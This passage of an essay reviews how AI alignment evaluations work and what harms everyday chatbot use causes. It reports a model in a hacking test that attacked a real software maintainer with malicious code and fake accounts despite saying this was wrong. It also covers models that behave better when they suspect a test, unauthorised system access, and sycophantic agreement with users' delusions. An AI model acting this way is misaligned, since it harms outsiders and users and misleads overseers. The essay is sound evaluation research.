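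Six months later, in October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. These tests are separate from the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI can test for a harm that doesn't meet the framework's criteria. By September 2026, it was also testing GPT-6 Astra on dangers that arise from the context of a conversation rather than from an explicit request, and on whether the model applied suitable limits for users under 18. These two tests partly address the complaints about static tests and a single imaginary user.

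OpenAI is revising its safety framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the new version to Astra's hacking ability. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it is tightening its standards more broadly as models become more capable.

Governments make similar choices. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers social effects closely tied to what models can do, "as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". The institute did study some diffuse harms, running surveys and randomised trials on emotional dependence and researching political persuasion, but it left out the economic effects that most concern people who hold the institutional view. That is reasonable for an organisation whose expertise is in testing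 AI systems, provided that somebody else studies wages and public finances.

### In defence of narrow tests

Evaluators can reply that a test does not have to cover every harm. A blood pressure test doesn't detect cancer, but doctors still use it because they know what a high reading means and what to do about it. They use other tests for other diseases. By the same reasoning, a test that reliably detects one kind of dishonesty is worth having even if it doesn't measure loneliness.

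A broader score may also be harder to interpret. Suppose a developer combines honesty and protection from dependence into one "user welfare" score. The old version of its chatbot scores 90 for honesty and 60 for protection from dependence, an average of 75. The new version scores 98 and 54, an average of 76. The combined score has risen although the chatbot has become worse for users like the student, and separate scores would have made this obvious.

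Narrow tests can also be realistic. *Operational Alignment* describes a method for testing whether a model follows a rule when ordinary working conditions create pressure to break it. The tester presents the same decision twice and changes one condition. For example, a bank that prohibits loans above a certain size might give its model the same application twice, once with a note from an impatient manager. If the model breaks the rule only when the note is there, the bank knows what to fix.

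Critics can accept all this, since Vishwarupe and colleagues only want anyone who reports a score to say which model, instructions, tools and users it applies to, and to write "not measured" where that is true. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. This leaves open whether a narrow test succeeds even on its own subject.

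Outsiders often can't tell which system a score describes. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* examines the public documents of 13 providers. No provider gives enough information to fully connect a published safety evaluation to the model customers are using. Even if a developer knows exactly what its test means, its customers may not know whether the result still applies.

Companies can also say that they learn about other harms by watching how people use their products, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, return visits and completed tasks measure the company's goals, which may not be the user's. For example, a student who uses a product for an hour every day would count as a success by those measures, even if the student isn't learning.

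The defence of narrow tests also does not justify the overall choice of which tests to run. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it had honesty tests and a standard the model failed to meet. A version that made users steadily more dependent could pass every test of its replies, and there would be no comparable test or standard to stop its release. Adding more narrow tests would not fix this if none of them measured effects on people.

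Ibrahim and colleagues suggest a way to test for harm to users without running a long human study for every new model. If experiments with people show that a particular pattern of replies makes users more dependent, developers can check each new version for that pattern automatically. This test would be as static and cheap as existing ones, but it would have a known connection to harm. Somebody would first have to pay for the human experiments, and then repeat some of them as models and users changed.

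## How far alignment evaluations measure alignment

The case for narrow tests assumes that a test of honesty actually measures honesty. Other teams can repeat the test to check the score, but teams that get the same score can still be wrong about what it means.

### From a score to a trait

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the student's chatbot is honest. She asks it 500 questions to which a false answer would please the user, and a judge model marks 480 of the answers as honest, a score of 96%. To conclude that the chatbot is honest, she has to make four inferences:

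1. The judge marked the answers correctly.
2. The chatbot would do about as well on other questions of this kind.
3. It would also do as well in ordinary use, with real users and longer conversations.
4. It gives honest answers because of a stable tendency that would carry over to situations nobody has tried.

Even the first inference can fail, because a judge that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell a dishonest answer from a mistake. Suppose the student uploads an essay and asks whether the chatbot has read all of it, and the chatbot says yes although it received only the first half. The answer was dishonest if the chatbot could tell that the file was incomplete, but a mistake if the app cut the file without leaving any sign. Gupta and colleagues checked only this first inference when they compared their judge model's scores with their own.

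*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on work tests that allow AI, traces construct validity to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. In 1955 they wanted a way to judge tests of attributes that have no single outcome to check against. A university can compare entrance exam scores with later grades, but no later event settles whether someone is honest, so researchers need several kinds of evidence. A chatbot's honesty score should stay about the same when someone rewords the questions, agree with other tests of honesty, and predict what users experience.

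On this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. The 96% score may be good evidence that the chatbot rarely flatters people about their essays but poor evidence that it would admit a mistake in a long coding task.

A test can mislead because it leaves out part of the trait it is meant to measure, or because something else raises the score, such as a pupil's skill at taking exams. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found that the first problem is common. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined, and only 34% specified which risks they left out. They also found that 79% of the benchmarks relied mainly or entirely on pass rates, and they object to presenting these rates as probabilities of unsafe behaviour.

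A pass rate is not a probability of harm, partly because users don't send requests in the same proportions as testers do. Yu and colleagues suggest adjusting for this:

*adjusted rate = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests*

Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. In a large collection of logged conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful or toxic. At those frequencies, the model would fail to refuse 1.1 self-harm requests and 6.9 hateful or toxic ones per 100,000 total requests, a sixfold difference. This estimate again relies on the third inference, that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts.

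### Saying one thing and doing another

The AI Security Institute obtained unusually direct evidence about the fourth inference by accident. In July 2026 it was testing how well models could hack, and had given them internet access and disabled some safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. This was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, an attack on a target through software it relies on. The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no harm to anyone. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned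 actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas", so it may have mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet connection. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers made up to 16 edits to that summary, stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it whether the attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

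After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't fall, and even with all 16 edits it went on to attack in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5's stated values did not predict its conduct. An evaluator who had only asked it questions would have concluded that it knew where the limits were and disapproved of crossing them. Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The size of this gap between statements and conduct depends on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, including Mythos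 5.

They think Mythos 5 used "motivated reasoning". For example, it noticed that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, though a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. They identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of those they saw supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed Mythos 5 to continue the task. Ordinary reasoning errors should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but acknowledge that they didn't know enough about the training to establish this. Their evidence comes only from hacking challenges, so it does not show that a chatbot's statements about friendship or flattery are equally poor guides to its behaviour.

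### When a model recognises a test

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models on them. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when a model refrained, the main reason it gave in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
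| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult. At least one of the zeros is therefore not a measure of restraint, and a more capable model with GPT-5.5's tendencies might go ahead with the attack.

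Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did far better, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement is due to better alignment and how much to evaluation awareness. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

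Like a pupil's skill at exams, evaluation awareness can raise a score without changing the trait being measured. This need not involve a plan to deceive, since a model may simply have learned to be more careful with prompts that look like tests. A study by the institute and the company Goodfire, which Bharadwaj summarises on the Alignment Forum, found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

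Other researchers have altered a model's internal activity to test how evaluation awareness affects its behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which suppressing one internal sign of this awareness moderately increased a model's misaligned behaviour. The model still misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its good score had depended only partly on awareness.

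Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested are hard to interpret because they may also weaken refusal directly. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found that awareness and refusal share some of the same internal machinery in an open-weight model. Suppressing the part linked to awareness also made the model refuse less often, even when its reasoning never mentioned a test. The mentions accounted for only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals. Researchers could therefore overestimate how much awareness had inflated the score. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* found that the size and direction of awareness's effect varied between models, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

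### Ten thousand clean tests

Even if no model ever recognised a test, evaluators would struggle to rule out rare failures. Let *p* be the chance that a model fails on any one use. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

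If a model passes *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that clean record is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the evaluator would need 300 million clean tests.

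Thirty thousand failures would be a minor fault if they were slightly flattering replies, but a disaster if they were attacks on software projects. Großmann adds that a failure can spread if a system copies itself or influences others, so a count of failures may understate the damage.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose the institute ran each of its 100 scenarios three times, which would fit the figure of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. With no failures in 300 runs, the bound for Opus 5.5 would be 1%. But runs of the same scenario are likely to give the same result. If they always did, the 300 runs would count as only 100 independent tests, and the bound would be 3%.

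A more serious problem arises when the tests differ from ordinary use. Suppose 1% of uses are very long tasks, and the model fails in a tenth of these but never in short ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 100,000 failures a day at 100 million uses a day. An evaluator who ran 10,000 short tests would see no failures and would calculate an upper bound of 30,000 a day. Running a million more short tests would lower the bound without making it more accurate. The bound can also be too low if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test. It can be too high if evaluators choose cases much harder than ordinary use, as they often do.

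### What the theorems prove

Engineers can prove that a sorting program will put every possible list in order, without relying on a sample of test lists. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, asks whether anyone could prove in the same way that an AI system is aligned. An ideal procedure would never pass a misaligned system, never reject an aligned one, and finish in a reasonable time. Agarwal proves that, under standard assumptions, no procedure can do all three for every system over an unlimited range of inputs.

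One of Agarwal's examples can be pictured as an alarm that receives readings between 0 and 1 and sounds whenever a reading is above its threshold. It counts as aligned if it sounds for at least 95% of the range, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not. A tester tries 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and both alarms sound every time. Because their results are identical, she has to give them the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

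A single test at 0.05 would have separated them. The tester failed because she didn't know where to look, and Agarwal's general proof likewise allows the boundary to fall anywhere that wasn't tested. People who evaluate language models are usually in the same position, because they don't know which of a vast number of possible conversations would go wrong. But the example also shows how much a tester gains from understanding how a system works.

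The other part of the proof concerns computing time. Checking even simple properties of common kinds of neural network is *NP-hard*, so unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method can settle every case without the required time growing enormously in the worst cases. For systems that can carry out any computation, the problem is undecidable, which means no method can settle every case even with unlimited time. Agarwal notes that today's language models do not strictly belong in this second group because their memory and precision are limited.

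These theorems concern a general method that has to work in the hardest cases. They do not prove that any particular model is misaligned, or that nobody can verify a particular property of a particular model. Partial guarantees are still possible. Some existing tools give exact answers for small networks, given enough time, and others quickly certify a network's behaviour over a limited range of inputs. Engineers can also prove properties of the software around a model. If they prove that the software can't send a payment without a person's signature, that guarantee holds whether or not the model is honest.

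Großmann discusses a more ambitious proposal, Guaranteed Safe AI, in which developers would prove that a system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world. The proof would be only as reliable as that model, which would have to include people like the maintainer of that software project. Nobody is close to having such a proof for a general-purpose chatbot.

Even well-designed tests of behaviour have a further limit. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they can give evidence of what a system does under the conditions tested, but not of why it does it. A model that is reliably honest and one that is honest only under test-like conditions might give identical answers throughout a test. This weakens claims about a model's values more than it weakens the practical use of tests. A bank that wants a model to follow its lending rules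 may not need to know why the model follows them, if the tests cover the situations in which the bank will use it.

### Better tests, audits and monitoring

Supporters of measurable alignment can accept all this and still defend their tests, because a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass. The clean record of 10,000 tests was consistent with 30,000 failures a day, but a single attack refutes the claim that a model never attacks outsiders. Imperfect tests have found real faults, including those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) similarly argues that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%.

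Failures in an evaluation can also mislead. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32% might be lower in a real network. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take such failures seriously, because some models also claim to be in a simulation during ordinary use.

Evaluators may be able to make models behave in tests more as they do in ordinary use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua et al. (2026) trained a model to add a particular kind of note to its code during evaluations, then adjusted its internal activity so that it wrote code in evaluations as it would in ordinary use. They could confirm that this worked because they had created the difference in behavior themselves. But nobody knows in advance how a commercial model behaves unobserved, and Feng's results suggest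 that this kind of adjustment might change more than the model's awareness of being tested.

Audits are more informative when investigators have substantial access. Järviniemi and colleagues could read the models' full reasoning, which is how they found that GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles. An outside audit can also improve a company's own checks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed some transcripts. The company noticed the gap while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident among the missed transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Claude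 reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an initial filter had flagged, so how reassuring this result is depends on how reliably Claude judges the behaviour of Claude models.

Monitoring after release addresses the gap between tests and use most directly. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares it with the monitoring of approved drugs. Trials before approval can't reveal every side effect, so doctors, patients and manufacturers report problems afterwards. Such reports helped American regulators discover that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation, mainly in males aged 12 to 17, and led to a warning and a changed dosage for that group. Monitoring AI systems also has limits, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the institute's testing that frontier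 models are becoming harder to oversee.

Weidinger and colleagues also want developers to compare their findings after release with the scores from before release, and to revise the tests where the two disagree. To check an honesty test, a developer could see whether the versions of its chatbot with higher scores gave users fewer false accounts of their own actions. This would test the third inference directly, but outsiders could not do it without the companies' records of ordinary use.

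## How much harm from everyday AI use has been found

Whether people need protection from everyday AI depends on how many of them have had a year like the student's, and on whether a chatbot was the cause. Researchers have looked for effects on loneliness, judgement, political opinions and skill, and have found some harm in each area, along with null results and some benefits. Most of the effects they can confidently attribute to ordinary use are small.

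### Loneliness and dependence

Young people who use AI as a friend tend to be lonelier than those who don't. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. AI companions might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to AI, or something else, such as moving to a new town, might lead to both. Gallup's researchers acknowledge that their survey doesn't show which explanation is right.

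Most of these young people, though, also have a strong friendship in person. Of those surveyed, 33% used an AI companion and about 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone in the other 7% used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the users.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT. For four weeks, participants talked to it for at least five minutes a day, by text or in one of two voice modes, about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. On average, they ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The experiment can't show whether the chatbot caused either change, because every group used it and the time of year might have had the same effect.

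People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after Fang and colleagues allowed for their earlier scores. This result resembles the student's story, but it is only a correlation, because the researchers randomised the kind of conversation and let participants choose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier because of the breakup. Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day and under 28 for the heaviest user, so the results may not apply to someone who talks to a chatbot until midnight.

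Voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time with the AI. But the voices made people talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the more expressive voice, compared with 4.4 by text), so once researchers adjust for time, they are no longer comparing groups formed at random.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included the comparison group that Fang and colleagues lacked. The researchers asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With so few people, the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. The participants were also paid volunteers rather than people who had sought out a companion.

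Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger effect on their relationships. The scale combined helpful and harmful effects, and participants judged the effect themselves, which weakens the finding as evidence of harm.

The best evidence that ordinary AI use affects loneliness comes from a randomised experiment. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). β is the estimated effect of the longer break, and the p-value means that a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the longer break had no effect. During the break, the two-week group also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. The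 difference in loneliness remained two weeks after people had gone back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02).

Few of these people had been using AI for company, and 84% used it most often for productivity. In written answers, participants described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. This fits the beginning of the student's story, when she first opened the chatbot for coursework and asked it questions instead of asking a classmate.

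The experiment has weaknesses that are hard to avoid. Participants knew which group they were in, and people who agree to give up AI for two weeks may take that as a cue to see friends. A break from television might have the same effect. The effect of stopping for two weeks also isn't simply the opposite of the effect of using a chatbot for a year. The result doesn't contradict the null result for Replika, because having regular users give up AI is a much bigger change than adding ten minutes of conversation a day.

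To study longer periods, researchers have had to observe people's existing chatbot use instead of assigning it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. How intensively people used chatbots at the start was only indirectly associated with their well-being a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who used chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower well-being.

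To get the size of an indirect association, one multiplies its links. A difference of one standard deviation in intensity of use (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically vary) went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. One standard deviation more time with others went with well-being that was 0.14 higher. So

*−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02*

By this route, an unusually heavy user's well-being would be about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower, which is too little to notice in one person. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same second survey, and unhappy people may see fewer friends and talk to chatbots more. Nearly two thirds of the original participants did not answer that survey, and they may have fared better or worse than those who did.

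Two other studies found benefits and possible harms in the same users. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, examined how the Reddit posts of 3,451 Replika users changed between the year before they first wrote about Replika and the year after. They compared this with the change among similar people who had not written about companion chatbots. Replika users' posts came to contain more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts, but also more expression of grief and more attention to other people. The comparison can account only for differences visible on Reddit, so if a bereavement led someone both to download Replika and to write more sadly, the sadder posts would look like an effect of Replika. In interviews, 18 users described emotional support and a safe place to practise social skills, as well as over-reliance and withdrawal.

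*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) analysed a survey of 467 American and British adults who used AI socially. People with closer bonds to the AI were much more likely to feel cared for and connected, but they were about as lonely as the others. A chatbot may comfort people without giving them more friends. The survey was taken only once, so it can't show whether the bond came before these feelings.

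### Distorted judgement

A chatbot could change what the student believes or how she decides without affecting her friendships. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, call this *situational disempowerment*. A person is disempowered in a given situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, or that her value judgements or actions don't reflect her own values. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. The team analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another graded the rest from "none" to "severe".

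They mainly graded the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what someone values or what she does after closing the app. They draw a comparison with a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how he understands his illness. The doctor could therefore disempower the patient, but whether she does depends on whether she acts in what he would consider his own interests. Similarly, a student who asks a chatbot whether to change her degree and follows its advice has handed over an important decision. If the advice suits what she cares about, she has not been harmed, even though the potential for disempowerment was real.

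| What the grading model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions | Each between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a value judgement that wasn't theirs | None found |
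| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | About 0.3% |

Severe potential therefore appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

In some of the severe cases, a user suspected relatives or officials of conspiring against them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users usually asked for this kind of agreement and then built on it. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way beliefs became distorted, and the model rarely made things up outright. In other cases, Claude wrote complete messages to a partner or relative, and the user sent them. Some users came back full of regret, saying things like "it wasn't me".

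The figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because they include only cases where the effect showed in the same conversation. Someone who sends a message and regrets it a week later may never mention it to Claude. But the figures are based on a model's interpretation of what users wrote, and nobody checked what had happened to the people involved.

Sharma and colleagues also examined how the rates changed over time. Anthropic does not keep ordinary conversations for long, so they used a different set of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which the user had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. A shift towards riskier subjects explains only part of the increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

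The rise might still reflect a change in who rated their conversations. As models improve, people have fewer simple failures to complain about, so a larger share of the rated conversations may be personal. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles. Sharma and colleagues couldn't attribute the rise to any one cause, and a rise among rated conversations doesn't establish that the rate rose among all users.

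People gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, perhaps because they already regretted it. But people who seemed to have adopted a distorted belief still rated the conversation above average, presumably because they didn't know anything was wrong. Satisfaction scores would therefore mislead a company that relied on them to detect this kind of harm.

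Training might not correct the problem either. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts that invited disempowering answers, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and picked the one that scored highest with a *preference model*, which is used in place of human raters during training. This did not much change how often the answers were disempowering.

The analysis covers one company's product. It also treats each conversation separately, so it would probably miss a habit like the student's, which built up over hundreds of ordinary conversations.

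### Persuasion

A chatbot's persuasion can benefit people, as when it talks someone out of a conspiracy theory. The worry is that whoever controls a persuasive system could use it on many people who don't realise what is happening. In May 2025, for instance, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects.

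AI is now more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and earned more if they did well. They moved people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it 4.6 points more.

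AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Participants seemed largely unable to tell when claims were false.

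In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more, an increase more than three times as large.

These effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on a new decision to give.

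The participants had also agreed to spend a median of 14 minutes in a conversation for research. In ordinary life, people can close the app or talk about something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much this matters. They built a chatbot service with web search and voice, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

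| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the change in support | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

One open conversation moved people about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument. The confidence interval for the covert effect on support includes zero, so the covert arguments may have had no effect or moved support slightly in the opposite direction. The attitude measure, which combined three questions, was more sensitive, but the effect on it was only just statistically significant.

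Part of the explanation is that the chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw the subject at all, although the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app to make it come up more often. Assuming the covert instructions affected only people who encountered the argument, the effect on them was still only about 0.07 standard deviations. A passing remark is presumably less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject. The service did change minds when Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a version that favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

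The covert group was slightly more likely than the control group to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued harder would risk losing customers.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily swing an election by adding a line to its chatbot's instructions. Velez and colleagues point out its limits. They studied one issue that few people feel strongly about, where opinions should be easier to move than in a bitter election. But they also told the chatbot to be discreet and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study, all of which may have weakened the effect. Even a small effect could matter in a close vote.

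The experiment also tested a chatbot that disagreed with its users. In the conversations that worried Sharma and colleagues most, Claude agreed with people and strengthened their existing beliefs. Nobody in the covert group spent eight weeks with a chatbot that did this, so the small effect on political opinions is no reason to expect sycophancy to have small effects.

### Skill

Experts who get used to AI may perform worse without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights suspicious growths, and in 22.4% in the three months after. This was a fall of 6 percentage points (95%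 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the fall, it would be one of the most serious effects in this area, because a missed growth can become cancer. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the difference. Doctors would also normally have the system switched on, and trials have generally found that it increases detection while in use. Patients could therefore be better off overall but still be at risk when the system failed.

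Learners may be more vulnerable than experts, because relying on AI can keep them from acquiring a skill in the first place. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than pupils who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where nobody had AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers. They did 127% better in practice and about as well in the exam as the pupils who had practised without AI.

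Using AI can also reduce how much adults learn at work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library they didn't know. Those who could use an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who couldn't. The experiment was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it shows that people learned less in one session but doesn't measure whether their programming got worse over a longer period.

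These two experiments identify a cause more clearly than the colonoscopy study, but people may disagree about whether the loss is a harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a sailor who has satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars isn't necessarily disempowered. But a lost skill matters most when people still need it to check the tool that replaced it, as the pupils may need mathematics to notice a chatbot's mistakes.

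### The prevention paradox

If most effects are small or rare, concentrating on the few people who are badly affected can miss most of the problem. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose explained in the 1980s that a large number of people at low risk may produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. In one of his examples, a woman over 40 was much more likely than a younger woman to have a baby with Down's syndrome, but women under 30 had so many more babies that about half of the affected ones were theirs.

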